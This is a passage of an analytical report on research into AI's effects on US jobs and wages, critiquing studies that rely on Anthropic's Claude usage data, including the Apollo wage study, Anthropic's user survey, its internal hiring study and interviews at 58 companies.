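The exposed workers did very slightly better. If Claude's unusual mix of users had hidden a large rise in unemployment, this comparison should have had a good chance of revealing it, so a large hidden effect on overall unemployment is less plausible. However, the comparison doesn't use another company's usage records, and the Felten score might misrank jobs in its own way.

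The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, uses the same survey to track employment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that the Budget Lab has found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in total employment, and that a 2026 follow-up that allowed for underlying differences between occupations reached the same conclusion.

These national averages could still hide problems for people starting their careers. SIEPR reports that unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute reports that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not the main cause. The rise in both groups is good evidence of a general slowdown, though AI could have made it worse for graduates.

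### The Apollo study of wages

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, Edlich and Slok (2026) report that inflation-adjusted wages in highly exposed occupations grew 6.7% less after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. They infer that firms are benefiting from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff, and estimate that workers lose $28 billion a year.

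The two economists combined Bureau of Labor Statistics wage figures for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 with Anthropic's observed exposure scores. They describe comparing occupations that score at least 0.5 with all the others, before and after the start of 2023. Only 11 of the 321 reach the cutoff, among them computer programmers, customer service representatives and data entry keyers.

The regression measures the level of pay, not its yearly change, so the estimate means that real wages in exposed occupations were about 6.7% lower from 2023 to 2025 than if they had kept pace with wages in other occupations.

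The cutoff matters a great deal. Edlich and Slok repeated the calculation with two others:

| Minimum score for "high exposure" | Estimated effect on real wages | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1.9% | Yes |
| 0.5 | −6.7% | Yes |
| 0.6 | −1.7% | No |

They write that the main result is between the other two, but it is more than three times as large as either. At a cutoff of 0.6, seven occupations remain in the exposed group and four drop out: statistical assistants, software testers, financial analysts and database architects. If each occupation counts equally, pay in those four would have had to fall by about 15%, relative to other jobs, to move the average from −1.7% to −6.7%.

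The results for blue-collar workers suggest a simpler explanation. The paper reports a statistically insignificant estimate of −38% for them, but a regression that only distinguished the 11 highly exposed occupations from the rest couldn't have produced it, because none of the 11 is blue-collar. The main regressions most likely used the exposure score itself, which runs from 0 to 1, instead of the cutoff. The 6.7% would then be the predicted difference between a job that scores 0 and one that scores 1, though no job scores 1. The predicted loss would be about 5% for programmers, who score 0.75, and about 1% for the average occupation in the sample, which scores 0.17.

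The large estimates for low earners are even less reliable. Edlich and Slok report a decline in pay of 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and 24.3% for service occupations, a group they illustrate with childcare workers, waiters and police officers. But the only service occupation that reaches the 0.5 cutoff is medical transcriptionists, whom the government classes with health care support workers. If the regression used the cutoff, the 24.3% describes transcriptionists, and if it used the score itself, the figure is a projection to a level of exposure far above that of most service jobs. Either way, it doesn't show that AI has cut waiters' pay by a quarter. Edlich and Slok advise caution about the service estimate because the sample is small.

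The finding of "no detectable employment effects" does not rule out heavy job losses. The estimate is a 6% fall in employment, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 11%. The paper's tables also show statistically significant declines in employment in service occupations and in the second-lowest quarter by pay. The claim that firms cut pay instead of jobs goes beyond this evidence.

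The Forbes objection applies to the whole Apollo study because the study uses Anthropic's exposure score. Edlich and Slok list their reliance on Anthropic's data as a limitation and say no other AI provider has released usage data for research, but they also compare the score with one that Microsoft researchers built from Copilot conversations. The two scores have a correlation of 0.55. Edlich and Slok did not repeat the wage test with the Copilot score, though they could have.

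Other evidence on pay is weaker. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) uses the Felten score and wage data for 22 broad occupational groups in 2019 and 2023. Wages grew more slowly in more exposed groups, by 6.5 percentage points for each unit of the score. This is close to Apollo's 6.7% only by coincidence, since the scales differ. About 3.9 of those points continued a trend from before 2019, and the remaining 2.7 were not statistically significant. A similar trend could explain some of Apollo's result.

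In the ADP records, base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares, changed less than employment did. Tucker found slightly slower earnings growth for young workers in exposed industries. These results are hard to reconcile with a large general fall in pay, particularly because having fewer beginners should raise an occupation's average wage. If a firm stops hiring junior analysts at $60,000, the average pay of its analysts rises even if nobody gets a raise.

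### How Claude data spread into other studies

Anthropic publishes its scores and usage totals for free, and other researchers have used them in several ways.

| Study | Source of jobs or pay data | Main measure of AI exposure or use | Role of Claude data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | ADP payrolls | β | Separates automating from complementary use |
| Frank and colleagues | Unemployment insurance claims | Eloundou and colleagues' task ratings | One of several checks |
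| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish registers | Survey of workers | None |
| SIEPR | Current Population Survey | Felten score | None |
| Edlich and Slok | Government wage survey | Observed exposure | Ranks all occupations |

The ADP study's 19% gap depends on β and not on Claude data. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use Anthropic's labels to divide occupations by how much of their Claude use is automated, and they find that young people's employment fell mainly where automated use was common. They cite this pattern as a reason to suspect AI, because interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce it. An important part of their argument about causes therefore depends on data from one company's users.

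The large number of programmers among Claude's users matters less here, because the labels describe the style of use within each occupation, not the number of conversations. Claude's users could still work differently from other people in their occupations. For instance, accountants might ask Claude for explanations while automating their bookkeeping with another company's software.

Casilli points out in his post that people who ask Claude for a translation need not be translators, so the automated share for translators could also reflect use by tourists and students. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's March 2025 data, which cover only the consumer product, for their main results. In an appendix, they report results with later data, which include the API.

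The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updated its tracker with usage data from Anthropic's March 2026 release and again found weaker employment in occupations where automated use was more common, but no clear relationship between employment and augmentative use. This is puzzling because the two shares add up to nearly 100% on Claude.ai, so they should show roughly opposite patterns. Dividing occupations in a similar way using Copilot or ChatGPT conversations would be a valuable check.

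### Comparison with the March study

For workers of all ages, these studies mostly agree with Massenkoff and McCrory that AI has not caused a large rise in unemployment. The main conflict is over unemployment insurance data, in which Massenkoff and McCrory saw no clear effect. Frank and colleagues found a large increase in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but no longer found one once they accounted for interest rates.

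Part of the difference may come from how researchers measure change. Suppose claims rise from 1.0% to 1.3% of workers in exposed jobs and from 3.0% to 3.3% in other jobs (invented figures). Both groups rise by 0.3 percentage points, so a comparison in points, like the March study's main test, shows no difference between them. Frank and colleagues measured proportional changes, which here would be 30% for the exposed group and 10% for the other. Because exposed workers usually have low unemployment, the choice between points and percentages can determine whether they appear to have fared worse.

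The March study found 14% fewer job starts among young workers in exposed occupations, a result at the edge of statistical significance, and the much larger ADP sample also shows falling employment in that age group. Since the ADP study ranks jobs by β alone, Claude's user base can't be the only reason for the pattern. The two studies' percentages aren't comparable, however, because a fall in job starts reduces employment only gradually, by an amount that depends on how quickly people leave their jobs.

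The March study's two groups diverged in 2024, when the ADP decline also becomes significant with firm controls. But job advertisements had been falling since spring 2022. Employers may have stopped advertising before the number of young workers visibly fell, or the household survey may have too few young respondents to date the change precisely.

Massenkoff and McCrory found no rise in unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations, although the ADP data show fewer of them in such jobs. Both findings can be true because young people who don't get exposed jobs may find other work, and first-time job seekers can't be assigned to an occupation in the household survey. The ADP sample doesn't show what happened to them either, because it includes people only once one of its firms hires them.

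## Anthropic's own research from April to November 2026

Neither Massenkoff nor McCrory appears to have answered the Forbes article directly. McCrory came closest in Allwork.Space's *Anthropic's Top Economist Explains What AI's Rapid Skills Growth Means* (2026), a reprint of an interview he gave Fortune in mid-March. He acknowledged an "extreme concentration" of coding use on Claude.ai, given how few people work in coding occupations.

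McCrory accepted the concentration but took it as evidence that AI would affect workers unevenly, whereas a critic would take it as evidence that Claude attracts programmers. The usage data fit both readings, but McCrory's also requires assuming that people use other AI products for a similar mix of work.

McCrory relied on official statistics for job losses, as the March study did. In June, on the Bloomberg podcast Odd Lots, he was cautious about the study's finding on young workers. According to The Transcript Desk's edited transcript, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, host Joe Weisenthal suggested that the 2021 hiring boom could explain the later weakness in the same occupations. McCrory agreed and added that remote work might be the real cause. Even data from every AI company would not show which explanation is correct.

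McCrory also described an analysis that didn't depend on Claude's user base. It used industry adoption rates from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which addresses the objection because it covers every AI product. He saw tentative signs that labor productivity had grown faster in industries where more firms used AI, but noted that total factor productivity suggested the opposite. The analysis was unpublished and concerned productivity, not jobs.

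From April to November, Anthropic's economists produced four further pieces of evidence about AI and work:

| Evidence | People covered | Outcome | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| April survey | 80,508 people with personal Claude accounts | Worry about losing work, reported productivity | Actual job losses, or the views of people who don't use Claude |
| July update | US households | Unemployment | Effects hidden by errors in the Claude-based ranking |
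| October workforce study | Anthropic's staff | Hiring, staffing and AI use | Hiring at ordinary companies |
| November interviews | People at 58 US companies that use Claude | Hiring and layoffs, as they described them | How common the changes are nationally |

The October and November studies include hiring decisions, which Claude's usage records lack. They address part of the complaint about missing outcomes, but everyone they cover works for Anthropic or one of its customers. The July update's outcome data cover the whole country, but the update still relies partly on Claude's records to determine who counts as exposed.

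### The survey of Claude users

In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI*, published on April 22, 2026, Massenkoff analyzed open-ended interviews about people's hopes and fears for AI. Interviewees were not asked directly about many of the things he wanted to measure, so Claude read their answers and inferred each person's occupation, whether they were early in their career, and whether they thought AI was replacing them or soon would.

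The share of respondents who saw a threat to their own job rose by 1.3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in their occupation's observed exposure. The predicted difference between computer programming, which scores 75%, and an occupation that scores zero is therefore about 10 percentage points. Respondents in the most exposed quarter mentioned the threat three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. On Odd Lots, McCrory said that young workers had expressed concern about job loss at twice the rate of senior workers.

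The correlation modestly supports the exposure score, since it suggests that the ranking fits what Claude users perceive. It isn't a fully independent check, because Claude inferred occupations partly from people's answers about what they had last used a chatbot for. If a biologist answered that she had fixed some code, Claude might have classed her as a programmer, and the same mistake can occur in the usage records. People may also worry because they have read that AI threatens programmers, even if nothing has changed at their own workplace.

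The survey is especially weak on jobs that companies automate through the API, such as customer service. A representative who lost her job to an automated system had no particular reason to have a personal Claude account, which she would have needed to take part.

One result shows a harm that observed exposure misses. People who reported larger speedups from AI generally worried more, but worry was also high among those who said AI slowed them down. Some artists and writers found AI too rigid for their own work, yet feared that its spread would make work harder to find. Their fear resembles 404 Media's complaint about creative workers who lose income to generated material without giving any task to an AI themselves.

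Anthropic acknowledges that the respondents chose to take part, that Claude's inferences could be wrong, and that the results reflect only what people happened to mention. It recommends confirming the results in structured surveys with direct questions. It has since announced a monthly survey that uses the same interviewing tool.

Anthropic has also polled people outside its user base. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that a study Anthropic released in October compared answers from 1,334 employees with those of 10,980 US adults. The study was about expectations of AI and did not measure employment, but a similar poll could also ask which AI products people use at work and whether their pay or duties have changed.

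### The July update on unemployment

In a July essay on X, McCrory repeated the March unemployment comparison with newer data. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath — yet*, reports that unemployment among workers in highly exposed jobs had still not worsened relative to other workers. The national unemployment rate was 4.2% in June, and McCrory did not expect AI to raise it noticeably over the following year.

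The update matters because AI products had improved and spread since the March study. But McCrory again used Claude data to define exposed workers, so if that data had misclassified paralegals in March, newer unemployment figures would not have corrected the mistake.

Lichtenberg gives neither the size of the new estimate nor its margin of error, so it isn't clear whether McCrory could detect a smaller effect than the 1 percentage point needed in March. A recent change would also be hard to see if he again averaged over the whole period since ChatGPT's release. Suppose AI began raising unemployment in exposed jobs by 2 points in January 2026. Averaged over the 43 months from December 2022 to June 2026, the effect would be

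2 × 6 ÷ 43 = 0.28 percentage points

which is far below the March detection limit. Monthly figures would reveal such a change sooner than the average would.

McCrory attributed the stable unemployment rate partly to AI's uneven abilities, noting that no occupation in O\*NET has all its tasks handled by Claude. People may have automated some of the remaining tasks with other products, but his conclusion is still plausible because complex work often needs someone to direct the AI and catch its errors.

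He also wrote that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs had softened over the past year. Anthropic (2026) also used outside evidence on this point in its June 2026 economic policy framework, citing Brynjolfsson and colleagues for the weaker growth of entry-level employment in exposed occupations.

### Hiring at Anthropic

The October study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), covers only the company's own workforce, but it connects how much people use AI with whom their employer hires, which researchers usually have to study separately. According to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), the study's data included personnel records, logs of AI agents' activity, calendars, Slack messages and the scorecards that managers fill in after job interviews. The researchers also interviewed 17 employees.

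Juniors fell from 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% of all technical staff to 14%. Over the same period, employees began handing much more work to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that agents' working hours overtook employees' in March and were six times as high by August.

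These percentages don't mean that Anthropic employs fewer juniors. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the company tripled in size over the past year. If technical hiring also tripled, 9% of the new total would be the same number of people as 27% of the old one.

A rough calculation for existing staff points to an increase. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic наймає досвічених співробітників та уникає молоді*, a Ukrainian news report, says that technical teams shrank from 61% to 56% of the workforce. For every 100 employees at the start, the number of junior technical staff would then be

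before: 100 × 0.61 × 0.21 = 13

after: 300 × 0.56 × 0.14 = 24

The dates of these figures don't match exactly, but the number of juniors probably grew a good deal while their share fell by a third. This fits what Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said on Odd Lots in June, that some teams were hiring "slightly fewer" young people than before.

Some evidence still suggests that AI reduced demand for juniors. In an internal survey in April, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to 华尔街见闻. Junior job postings had fallen especially sharply since December 2025, according to the study as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). Without AI, the company might have hired many more juniors.

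AI also took over tasks from people who kept their jobs. One product design team wrote short text for Claude's website until AI began doing it in the spring, and the team then moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Among employees with at least a year at the company, monthly moves between departments were 50% more common in 2026 than in 2025. Anthropic could find new roles for people partly because it was growing fast, and a firm with flat sales would have fewer roles to offer.

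Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a "leading indicator" for the wider economy. It may be one for other software companies, whose staff do similar work with similar tools, but the comparison is weaker for a hospital or a bank. Anthropic's rapid growth and prominence may also have changed its hiring independently of agents. For instance, a well-known company can attract experienced applicants who would once have ignored it.

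Bot Mutiny describes doubts that outside researchers expressed to the Guardian. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said the study reflected the viewpoint of "a company that wants to sell shares" and lacked an independent assessment. His second objection is stronger because outsiders can't check Anthropic's personnel records or managers' answers, whereas anyone can download the household survey behind the March study.

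Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it shortsighted to move software work to AI while hiring fewer beginners. Baker's criticism is of the practice, not the figures. Morgan Frank, whose study of unemployment insurance records found that jobs exposed to AI had deteriorated before ChatGPT, warned of "AI-washing" in the wider labor market, meaning that bosses credit AI for cuts they might have made anyway. A similar bias could affect managers at Anthropic, where one employee described constant pressure to use Claude for everything.

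### Interviews at 58 companies

On November 23, Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory published *Working with AI*, which drew on 66 interviews at 58 US companies. According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), the companies included startups, manufacturers, hedge funds, law firms and trucking companies. All were Claude customers, though many also used other AI tools. The interviews were anonymous, and the researchers chose the companies for variety rather than to represent the economy.

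Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described eliminating a job that someone held. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) attributes most of the reductions to companies that planned to expand without the extra staff this would once have required. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company used an agent to check documents against its approval rules and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%.

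Interviews can reveal such decisions better than payroll records can. Imagine a company with 100 employees that had planned to grow to 130 but stops at 110 because of AI. Its payroll records would show the ten new jobs but not the 20 it decided against, which a manager could describe in an interview. But this requires trusting the manager's account of the original plan and why it changed. At least 50 of the 58 companies had only one interview, so there was usually no second account to compare it with.

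The study also lacked a comparison group. Hiring was slow across the US economy, and companies without Claude may have cut their hiring plans too. The interviewees attributed the reductions to AI, but they couldn't observe how their companies would have fared without it. Humlum and Vestergaard, who could compare workplaces in Denmark, found that those that adopted chatbots hired young workers at about the same rate as others.

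Some of the lost work would not appear in US unemployment data. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that nine companies cut outsourced work, including software development, customer service and legal services. Faisal notes that offshore contractors were among the first affected. If a US retailer ends its contract with a call center abroad, the Current Population Survey does not count the people who lose their jobs. The March study's flat unemployment figures are therefore compatible with AI having displaced workers in other countries.

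The effects on beginners differed between companies. One company stopped needing junior analysts because executives could query its databases themselves with AI. At a law firm where AI could draft some documents, junior and senior lawyers reviewed the drafts together so that the juniors would still develop judgment.

Who appears to gain from Claude depends on whom Anthropic asks. In the April survey, most personal account holders who identified a beneficiary of their higher productivity named themselves. In the company interviews, 55% of the uses with a clear benefit raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs and only 7% directly benefited employees, according to 虎嗅网. The questions differed, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But Anthropic had noted in April that business users might be more likely to say their employers gained. If answers vary this much between two groups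 that both use Claude, users of other products could differ as well.

### Outside researchers and Claude's records

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude usage: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each analyzed about 250,000 conversations from April and May through the program formerly called Clio, and Anthropic published the resulting totals. The groups were free to publish findings inconvenient for the company, although it could review their work for accuracy, privacy and confidential information.

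The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output before using it. This matters for observed exposure, which gives extra weight to automated use, because a person who hands over a task may still have a lot of work to do. The Oxford group studied users' feelings, and METR is estimating how much time coding agents save. None of the three studied employment or wages.

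The program makes research on Claude more independent, but it doesn't add data on users of other products. The outside groups also can't read the conversations to check how Claude sorted them. They first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could compare the sorting with the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's records, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic therefore ran into a problem similar to the one Forbes raised, since some questions that suited one group of AI users didn't suit another.

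Clark told Odd Lots that the law should eventually require AI companies to disclose such information. If the law covered OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic, researchers could calculate observed exposure from several companies' records and see which occupations' scores changed.
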